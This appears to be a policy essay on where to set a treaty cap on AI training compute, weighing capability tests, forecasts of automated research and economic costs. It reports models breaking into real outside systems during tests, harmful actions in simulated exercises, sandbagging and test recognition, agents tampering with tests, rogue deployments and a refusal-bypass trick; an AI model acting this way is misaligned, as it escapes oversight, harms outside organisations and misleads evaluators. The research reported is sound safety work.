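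On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its safety policy. The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would once have made in two, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part. It said it had based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic had said a day earlier that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

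The observed acceleration was close to the threshold. In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

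Anthropic also told investors that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A regulator who lowers a cap in step with measured progress would have the same problem. If methods went from improving sixfold a year to improving 36-fold a year and the regulator noticed six months late, the margin would have shrunk by a factor of 6 in that time instead of 2.4.

### Fast and slow forecasts

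The AI Futures Project expects the automation reported at Anthropic to go much further. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the contributors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures and projects that research will be close to fully automated by the end of 2027.

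Erdil expects this to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

A cap would push back both forecast dates, by an amount that depends on how much progress comes from larger runs. Forecasting models such as those in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) often use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the quality of the methods. If automation arrives at a certain level of effective compute, and larger runs and better methods contribute equally to its growth, freezing run size doubles the wait. One year becomes two, and thirteen years become twenty-six. If methods supply 80 per cent of the growth, the wait is only a quarter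 longer, so one year becomes fifteen months and thirteen years become about sixteen. Kaplan's account of recent progress fits the smaller delay better.

Even if Erdil's forecast is correct, it does not show that the margin is safe against other dangers. At threefold progress a year, a hundredfold margin runs out after 4.2 years, long before 2040, even without automated researchers. If a model can help somebody attack computer networks or make a biological weapon well before it can do all of AI research, the slow forecast gives little reason to think those abilities are far off.

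### What restrictions on research add

MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research as well as training. It would stop work on making training more efficient, including methods for training on small or scattered clusters. These restrictions are meant to prevent anyone from developing dangerous methods, whereas a plain cap applies only when somebody uses such methods in a run that is too large.

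In the explosion model, restricting research effort extends the margin much more than lowering the cap does. If a government cuts research effort to a tenth, every doubling takes ten times as long. At r = 1.2, a tenfold margin then lasts almost fifteen years instead of eighteen months. Lowering the cap tenfold would extend the eighteen months only to 29. The comparison assumes inspectors can enforce the cut in effort, which is much harder than counting chips in a large data centre.

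Which inputs to restrict depends on how well labour replaces experiments. Larsen and Dean's proposal would cut research compute 4.4-fold. If the cut reduced only experiments, Greenblatt's formula implies that progress would slow by a factor of about 1.9. If AI did nearly all the research and the cut also applied to the chips it runs on, progress would slow by the full factor of 4.4. Larsen and Dean count internal use of AI for capabilities research towards their limit. This is an important part of the design, because a rule that excluded such use would achieve very little if AI labour replaces experiments easily.

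Outsiders can check compute accounts. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. But compute accounts can miss ideas that take little compute to test. Westover and Sheffield's proposed definition of capabilities research treats work that uses little computation as negligible, yet the experiments behind a quarter of the innovations in Barnett's list used hardly any FLOP. Some of those experiments needed many chips for a short time, so a log of jobs might catch them. A researcher testing an idea on eight chips would leave almost no trace, and Barnett concludes that limits on compute need legal restrictions alongside them.

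Without such restrictions, improving methods eventually defeat all compute controls. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. An H100 running for a year at 40 per cent of peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so after an 8,000-fold improvement in methods, it could produce in a year a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP. That improvement takes six and a half years at a steady doubling every six months, or a little over three and a half years in the explosion model with r = 1.2.

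Some people would restrict research only once automation becomes dangerous. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes thresholds for specific automated research activities. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff into other work, such as deploying existing AI across the economy. This would give up much less than stopping research now, and it seems reasonable if Erdil is right about the pace. But if the AI Futures Project is right, governments may have only months between a clear signal and full automation, and the signals so far have been late and disputed. MIRI's restrictions would apply from the first day of the agreement, so they don't depend on anybody recognising when automation becomes dangerous, but they would also stop a lot of harmless research.

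## What tests of present models show, and how they could set the line

MIRI would restrict training and research without waiting for proof of danger. Governments that want evidence first have to test existing models and see how much training compute the dangerous ones took.

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually publish enough to calculate the models' training compute. For most other models, outsiders can only guess.

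### The length of task a model can finish

METR's "time horizon" is the measure available for the widest range of models. METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

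The model succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, and β determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people.

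| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | a little over 10^25 | 4 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | about 3 × 10^24 | 54 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | perhaps 7 × 10^25 | 12 hours |

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures for GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, and METR published the other two in 2025. The compute figure for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, follows from its 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. The compute figure for Opus 4.6 is Nesov's guess for the whole Opus 4 series.

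In this table, release date predicts a model's ability better than training compute does. Kimi K2 Thinking handled tasks thirteen times as long as GPT-4 could, with less than a third of the training compute. If Nesov is right, Grok 4 was trained with seven times as much compute as Opus 4.6, yet it managed tasks less than a sixth as long. A claim that a certain amount of training compute is safe therefore needs a date.

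### Models trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP

OpenAI ran the most thorough public test of a model this size before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, when it tried to build the most dangerous version of the model it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to improve the model at biology tasks relevant to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and at hacking exercises. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. In biology, it did slightly better than other open-weight models.

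This is good evidence, because retraining is what a determined attacker would do with a downloaded model. But OpenAI reached its conclusion by comparing the model with o3, so any mistake in o3's rating would also affect its conclusion about this model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls this a relative assessment. The report distinguishes it from testing for a specific skill that attackers lack, and from simulating much of an attack with and without the model's help. Those two methods require more resources but give more direct evidence.

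Safeguards offer little protection for open-weight models, so whatever such a model can do is effectively available to anyone with the chips to run it. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

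These results are also getting old. If methods improve sixfold a year, a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 is equivalent to a run of about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP with the methods of August 2025. OpenAI's test is therefore poor evidence about what someone could train with the same compute now, though it is still fairly good evidence about gpt-oss-120b.

### Models probably trained with 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP

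Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, but the company has not said which. Nesov's guess would put the Opus 4 series below that level, including the first Claude Opus 4, from May 2025.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, the safety document it published with the model, describes a small trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic considered a ratio of 2.8 or less acceptable and a ratio of 5 a significant added risk. Both averages had an error of 13 points either way, so the true ratio could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards because it could not rule out the danger.

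*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on a larger trial, which tested laboratory work instead of written plans. In it, 153 novices attempted tasks resembling steps in making a virus. The core tasks were completed by 5.2 per cent of those with access to leading AI models and 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet (roughly four people and five people). The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI multiplied novices' success by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably helped novices much less with laboratory work than with written plans, though the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of their success.

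The evidence on hacking is stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which it estimates would take a skilled person 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Anthropic also had the model try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or any weaker Claude model automating AI research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. METR accepted the conclusion because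 of its own tests, and because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating any key field since its release.

### Models probably trained with more than 10^26 FLOP

Grok 4 is the clearest member of this group, and it is not a strong model by 2026 standards. The Mythos and Fable models are much stronger, but estimates of their training compute are guesses. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was the first model to capture AISI's whole simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target. In Anthropic's Firefox test, it produced 181 working attacks, compared with two for Opus 4.6.

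Only two months separated the two releases. If methods improve sixfold a year, they improved by a factor of about 1.35 in that time, so most of the jump presumably came from a larger training run or from something particular to Mythos. If Mythos Preview took around 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0, then a cap of 10^26 would have delayed a serious hacking ability. This is probably the best public evidence that a cap at the frontier could have some effect, although it depends on two guesses about compute.

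Hacking ability has also grown quickly across the field. *Frontier models double reliability every 4.7 months, pushing benchmark limits* cites a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A November 2025 estimate had put the doubling time at about twice as long. The February estimate was based on attempts limited to 2.5 million tokens each, so a well-funded attacker could do better.

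In early 2026, METR gained access to the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The models' compute is undisclosed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) finds that agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. One project was to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing its source code. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

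METR's November tests of AI research ability, by Kinniment and colleagues, show a similar divide. The models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Zinner reports that Anthropic did not consider Mythos 5.2 close to replacing all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. But a model can speed up a research team without replacing it, and METR had estimated earlier that month that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

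The evidence on biology is vaguer. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), refers to concerning results in Anthropic's trials of biological assistance and to potential attempts at weapons misuse that the company blocked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Neither source gives figures for particular models, so neither helps to locate the onset compute.

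### Break-ins during tests

In 2026 several models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic has found four such incidents, involving early or finished versions of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and an internal research model. In a testing partner's exercises, the models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. AISI reported a separate incident in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president discussed the OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face and wider patterns across the industry.

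The incidents are evidence that some models can break into real organisations without human help. If the Opus models used less than 10^26 FLOP, that ability already exists under a cap at today's frontier, at least against weak targets.

Anthropic says in its assessment of the incidents that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never set a model an exercise that had mixed signs of being simulated and real, and that could not be solved within the permitted area. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the exercise cannot establish how they would behave on a real network. Past incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic's first search covered about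 141,000 transcripts and missed the earliest case.

Anthropic concluded in its August report that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR staff examined that conclusion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with it as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

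If present models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to do great harm, that protection weakens under a fixed cap as better methods make new models more capable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR thought agents at the four companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

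### Why a clean result proves little

Tests may understate what a model can do. When the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath appeared in late 2024, leading models solved less than 2 per cent of it. Soon afterwards o3 solved 25 per cent, with much more inference compute, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy noted in a 2025 call for better tests. The first result therefore did not show the limit of that generation of models. Better scaffolds can also raise a model's ability after the test without retraining, so an old result can come to understate what the model can do.

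A model may also recognise a test and act more cautiously than usual, or deliberately do badly (known as sandbagging). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. It adds that dangerous abilities might change suddenly with scale. Tests of smaller models would then give no warning about larger ones, which would be a particular problem for setting a cap.

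Further training can partly counter sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the ability without the password. The method works less well for abilities that nobody can demonstrate, which presumably include the most worrying ones. Researchers can also get a rough estimate of how reliable tests are by planting a hidden ability in a model and seeing how often testers find it.

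Tests can also become too easy. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence for an upper limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved an estimate of about 14 hours to 8 or 20. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. The scale is also less certain for long tasks because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research also no longer separate its models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

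Harder tests need not be expensive by AI companies' standards. Paying one programmer to complete a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's rates, while a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Lee expects finding skilled people willing to spend weeks on a test to be a harder problem than the cost.

Some errors in testing overstate the danger. Most tests use tidy tasks with a clear measure of success, and agents do worse on untidy ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that benchmark scores would predict with those that OpenAI and Google observed in their own research. At 80 per cent success, the predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. METR also found apparently successful runs in which an agent had tampered with the test instead of doing the task. A regulator who relied only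 on benchmarks could conclude that AI research was close to fully automated when it was not.

### How far a result should change the estimate

Finding a dangerous ability is much more informative than failing to find one. A model that breaks into a realistic network has the ability, whatever the faults of the test, but a model may fail only because the testers used too small a budget or the wrong tools. Open Philanthropy wants tests hard enough that a good score is convincing evidence of danger. Most existing tests are useful only for ruling out danger, and only until models do well on them.

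Suppose someone thinks there is a probability p that a dangerous capability needs less than 10^26 FLOP with present methods. Testers examine the best model of that size, using a test that detects the danger, if it is there, with probability s. If safe models never fail the test, the probability after a clean result is

p × (1 − s) / (p × (1 − s) + 1 − p)

If a model has a one in three chance of being dangerous, and a test that detects danger 80 per cent of the time finds none, the probability that the model is dangerous falls to 9 per cent. If the test detects danger only half the time, the probability falls to 20 per cent. Getting it down to 1 per cent would take a test that detects danger 98 per cent of the time, and nobody has shown that any current test is that good.

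The quality of the test matters much less when the result is positive. Even if one safe model in twenty sets off a false alarm, a positive result raises the one-in-three estimate to 89 per cent with the better test and 83 per cent with the worse one. Poor elicitation therefore mainly makes clean results less reliable, and those are the results a developer would cite in favour of a higher cap.

Repeating the test helps only if its failures to detect danger are independent. If each test detects danger 80 per cent of the time, passing a second, independent test would lower the probability of danger from 9 per cent to 2 per cent. But a model that can recognise one test can probably recognise the next. If half of the 20 per cent chance of a miss comes from a cause that affects every test, repetition cannot bring the probability of danger below about 5 per cent.

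A clean test also becomes less reassuring as methods improve. Suppose the other two-thirds of the original probability is spread evenly over the four factors of ten between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP. After the clean test with 80 per cent detection, there is a 32 per cent chance that the danger needs less than 10^27 FLOP. Once methods have improved tenfold, which takes 1.3 years at sixfold progress a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP will do what a run of 10^27 FLOP could do at the time of the test. The chance that a run of 10^26 FLOP is enough for the danger will then be 32 per cent, almost the one-third estimated before the test.

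### A procedure for setting the line

Negotiators could set a cap from test results as follows.

1. Choose a candidate amount of training compute and find the strongest existing model that used no more than that. An auditor has to confirm its compute, since outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of four or more.
2. Remove the model's safeguards and test it for every capability on an agreed list, with the best available tools, a large inference budget and further training.
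3. If any dangerous capability appears, repeat the tests on models trained with less compute until one comes out clean.
4. Divide the clean model's compute by a buffer, and set the cap there.
5. Retest on a fixed schedule and after any large advance in tools or methods, and lower the cap if necessary.

The buffer has to cover everything that could improve before regulators can act on the next test. If later tools will be worth a factor of e in training compute and methods improve by a factor of a each year, then

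buffer = e × a^t

where t is the time between tests plus the time regulators need to lower the cap, in years. With a threefold gain from later tools, sixfold progress, tests every six months and three months to change the rule, the buffer is about 11. A clean test at 10^26 FLOP would then support a cap of about 9 × 10^24. With yearly tests the buffer rises to 28 and the cap falls to about 3.6 × 10^24. Frequent testing therefore allows a noticeably higher cap for the same protection.

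The buffer allows for future improvement but does not correct for a faulty test. The remaining 9 or 20 per cent is the chance that the tested model was already dangerous. A lower cap reduces that chance too, but how much of it to accept depends on what benefits would be lost under the cap.

The cap depends more on which capabilities negotiators count than on any of these numbers. Suppose they count the ability to break into real organisations unaided. The incidents suggest that models of perhaps 7 × 10^25 FLOP have it, so the cap would have to be based on a smaller model. The best-tested candidate is gpt-oss-120b, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and dividing by 11 gives a cap of roughly 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of what MIRI proposes. The cap should arguably be lower still, because that test used a model made with 2025 methods. If negotiators instead count only the complete automation of AI research,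 even the strongest models seem to lack the capability for now. Using Nesov's guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0, the cap would be about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, sixty times higher. METR's evidence on research speed suggests that this second cap is too high, because AI could shorten the life of the buffer long before it automated research completely.

A cap at the lower figure would not remove hacking abilities that existing models already have, but it would slow their spread. Companies can keep the strongest hacking models behind safeguards, monitor their customers and withdraw access, as Anthropic did for a time with Fable when the US government banned it. Nobody could do this with a new open-weight model of the same strength. The lower cap would still protect less against an existing ability than against one that no model has yet.

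The first round of tests can use existing models, but retesting has to cover new methods, and somebody has to train a new model to find out what those methods can do. MIRI objects to capability limits in general because testing comes after training. The testers could reduce the risk by starting with a run at a hundredth of the cap and increasing its size in steps, with a full set of tests at each step. This would work only if abilities grow smoothly rather than appear suddenly.

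### Buffers in company policies

AI companies have used similar buffers in their safety policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. The company designed the tests to give a warning somewhat below the level of ability it considered dangerous. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

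Under a cap that keeps training runs the same size, effective compute grows only through better methods. If methods improve sixfold a year, a fourfold increase in effective compute takes about nine months. If they improve twelvefold, it takes a little under seven. Anthropic's three-month rule would therefore have applied first, and it seems the better model for a treaty.

Anthropic's present threshold for AI-driven acceleration includes another kind of buffer, because the company can treat it as met based on forecasts alone, before the lagging evidence arrives, as it did in November 2026. But Zinner points out that Anthropic kept the forecasts, among other material, out of METR's public assessment. Outsiders therefore cannot check them.

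The company precedents also show how easily a developer can change the rules it is tested under. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its first two risk reports. According to a critic whose list Mowshowitz reproduces, the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A treaty would need to fix its list of capabilities, its buffer and its testing dates in advance, and use testers whose findings no developer could veto.

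## What a lower cap would cost

The loss from a lower cap is the difference in value between the AI people would otherwise have had and the AI they have under it, not the total value of AI. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models, so they would lose nothing on the first day but would miss out on future improvements. Miotti's 2023 treaty would ban possessing any model above the cap, so people would also lose services they already use.

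### The loss at four caps

A rough model gives the delay at each cap. Suppose that matching the best public model would take 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, which is Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0. Suppose also that methods improve sixfold a year and that, without a cap, the largest runs would grow fivefold a year from 10^26. A model due in one year would then have 30 times today's effective compute. Under a cap C that already binds, developers reach the same level after

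t = ln(30 × 10^26 / C) / ln 6

years, and the delay is t minus one.

| Cap (FLOP) | Time before a new model can match today's best | Delay to a model otherwise due in one year | Models people lose at once if the rule also bans their use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | none | none | probably none |
| 10^26 | none | 0.9 years | Grok 4, and by Nesov's guess the Mythos and Fable models |
| 10^25 | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | nearly all the leading closed models |
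| 10^24 | 2.6 years | 3.5 years | those, and open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b |

A cap of 10^27 FLOP would start to cause delays after about seventeen months, when growing training runs would reach it. If Kaplan is right that a developer can stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP, the delay at each of the three lower caps is 0.9 years shorter, and a cap of 10^26 causes almost no delay.

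A ban on using models above the cap would do less harm at 10^26 than it seems to, because a developer could train a replacement of about the same strength in a month or so. At 10^25, the ban would set users back by eight months if training runs have been growing and methods improving at these rates, or by 1.3 years if only methods have been improving. At 10^24, it would set them back by 1.3 to 2.6 years. These figures assume that somebody has already trained a good model just under the cap.

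Amazon may have pretrained a model about six months behind the best public closed model with less than 10^25 FLOP. Its open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 55 billion active parameters. By the rule of 6, Ergo's pretraining stayed below 10^25 FLOP if it used no more than 30 trillion tokens. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Ergo 177 days behind the best public closed model.

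### What the best models are worth

Revenue is the most visible evidence of value. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue reached $16.8 billion, and the company was profitable on an adjusted basis, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. Its run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, was about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic also warned in the same filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*.

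These sums are what customers pay for existing models. Anthropic could keep selling those models under a cap that left them in use, so its current revenue is a poor measure of what such a cap would cost. Revenue also excludes any value customers get from the service beyond its price.

The extra that customers pay for frontier quality is closer to what they would lose if existing models were banned. In September 2026 the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and cost 60 per cent as much, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026). Mozilla also found an open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30 per cent of the price. If Anthropic's customers could all switch like this but choose not to, they presumably value the difference at 40 to 70 per cent of what they pay, or $32 to $57 billion a year. This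 estimate is loose because list prices are per token, and one model may use far more tokens than another on the same job. Some of the premium also pays for reliability, security and contracts.

Many users do choose the cheaper models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that had taken Anthropic's run rate past $65 billion. By August, Fireworks, which hosts models for others, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's API at the end of March. Token counts are a poor guide to value, since a trivial job can use as many tokens as an important one. But Cloutier and colleagues also say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, so paid work has spread to open models in about a year and a half.

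Frontier quality doesn't stay scarce for long either. Raschka measures how long ago a public closed model first reached the score of a newly released open one. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mozilla estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from METR's task lengths, and considers either kind of model adequate for tasks under eight hours. So a buyer of the best model is mostly paying to have certain abilities a few months early. A cap could still set society back by more than a few months, because open developers learn partly from the leaders' outputs and published ideas, and a cap that applied to everyone would slow both groups.

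### The case that any binding cap costs too much

People who oppose caps care mostly about what future models could do, and medicine is their best example. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book made superintelligence a widely discussed risk, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that refusing to build it is also deadly, because 170,000 people die every day. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it.

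His simplest model considers only people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. With a probability x that it kills everybody at once, building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 per cent. Even if it added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

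Caps also threaten investments that companies have already made. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. If its models stopped improving, competitors could catch up and push prices down. Cloutier and colleagues describe a similar fear that open models will turn AI into a commodity and ruin the leading laboratories' margins.

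A lower cap would also give an advantage to anyone who ignored it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best public American model on 3 December. If the United States alone adopted a cap of 10^25 FLOP, its best models would not improve for over a year, and a Chinese developer that kept up its earlier pace would catch up in about three months. American companies may have stronger private models, in which case catching up would take longer. The cap would hold back everyone who complied without preventing the danger, which would come from other developers instead.

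### Delay, exemptions and other uses for the chips

Bostrom's 97 per cent applies to a choice between superintelligence now and never, but a cap that governments later lift would only postpone it. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 per cent of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile for people now alive if it cut the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

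Bostrom's timing models often favour a delay of a few years when the initial risk is high. He would prefer to advance quickly to the edge of superintelligence and pause briefly before full deployment, which is an argument against a low cap today. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence mundane considerations*, a critic worried that people would quote the paper as a general case for speed, although it sets aside most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that the paper's focus on existing people was one part of a complete view and not the view he would finally endorse.

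In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years but still wants to slow down. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. Present models are capable enough, and he believes an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't want training to stop, so his argument supports some delay but not any particular cap.

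Supporters of a cap can also reply that models would keep improving under it, as assumed in the table. MIRI can't make this reply, because its draft would restrict research and allow only approved methods. If the restrictions halved the pace of progress on a logarithmic scale, new models would take 2.6 years to match today's best under a cap of 10^25 and 5.1 years under a cap of 10^24. If the restrictions stopped progress, no permitted model would ever match today's best.

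Exemptions for medical technology and similar uses, which MIRI's draft treaty allows, would recover some of the loss. In the version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article IV lets an executive council approve exemptions by a two-thirds vote, and exempt runs below 10^24 FLOP could have a presumption of approval.

Many narrow medical models would hardly need an exemption. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^22 FLOP to train. ESM3, a larger protein model from 2024, took about 1.07 × 10^24 and would have needed an exemption from MIRI's cap. But the cures that Amodei and Bostrom hope for depend on general AI that can do scientific research. Exempting such AI would allow the systems the cap is meant to prevent, and biology is one of the fields where people fear misuse most.

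A cap would strand less investment than Anthropic's commitments suggest. Anthropic has committed roughly $110 billion a year to the end of 2030, while a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so ten such runs a year would use little more than 1 per cent of the money. Because the cap applies only to single runs, the other chips could still be used for experiments and customers. Investors could still lose a great deal if competition drove prices down, but customers would gain much of what investors lost.

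### Growth against extinction in economic models

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to put growth and extinction into the same sum. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from the value of a year of life, which for an average American is about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption. Let g be the growth that AI brings each year and δ the yearly chance that it kills everyone. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

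6 × δ < g

At 10 per cent growth, people should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to about 1.7 per cent. That limit falls as they get richer, so at some point they should stop. How soon depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In Jones's model, with a yearly risk of 1 per cent and γ = 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent.

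A second model treats the risk as a single gamble taken when AI arrives. The table shows the largest extinction risk that would be worth accepting.

| What AI brings | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10%, and yearly mortality halved from 1% to 0.5% | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

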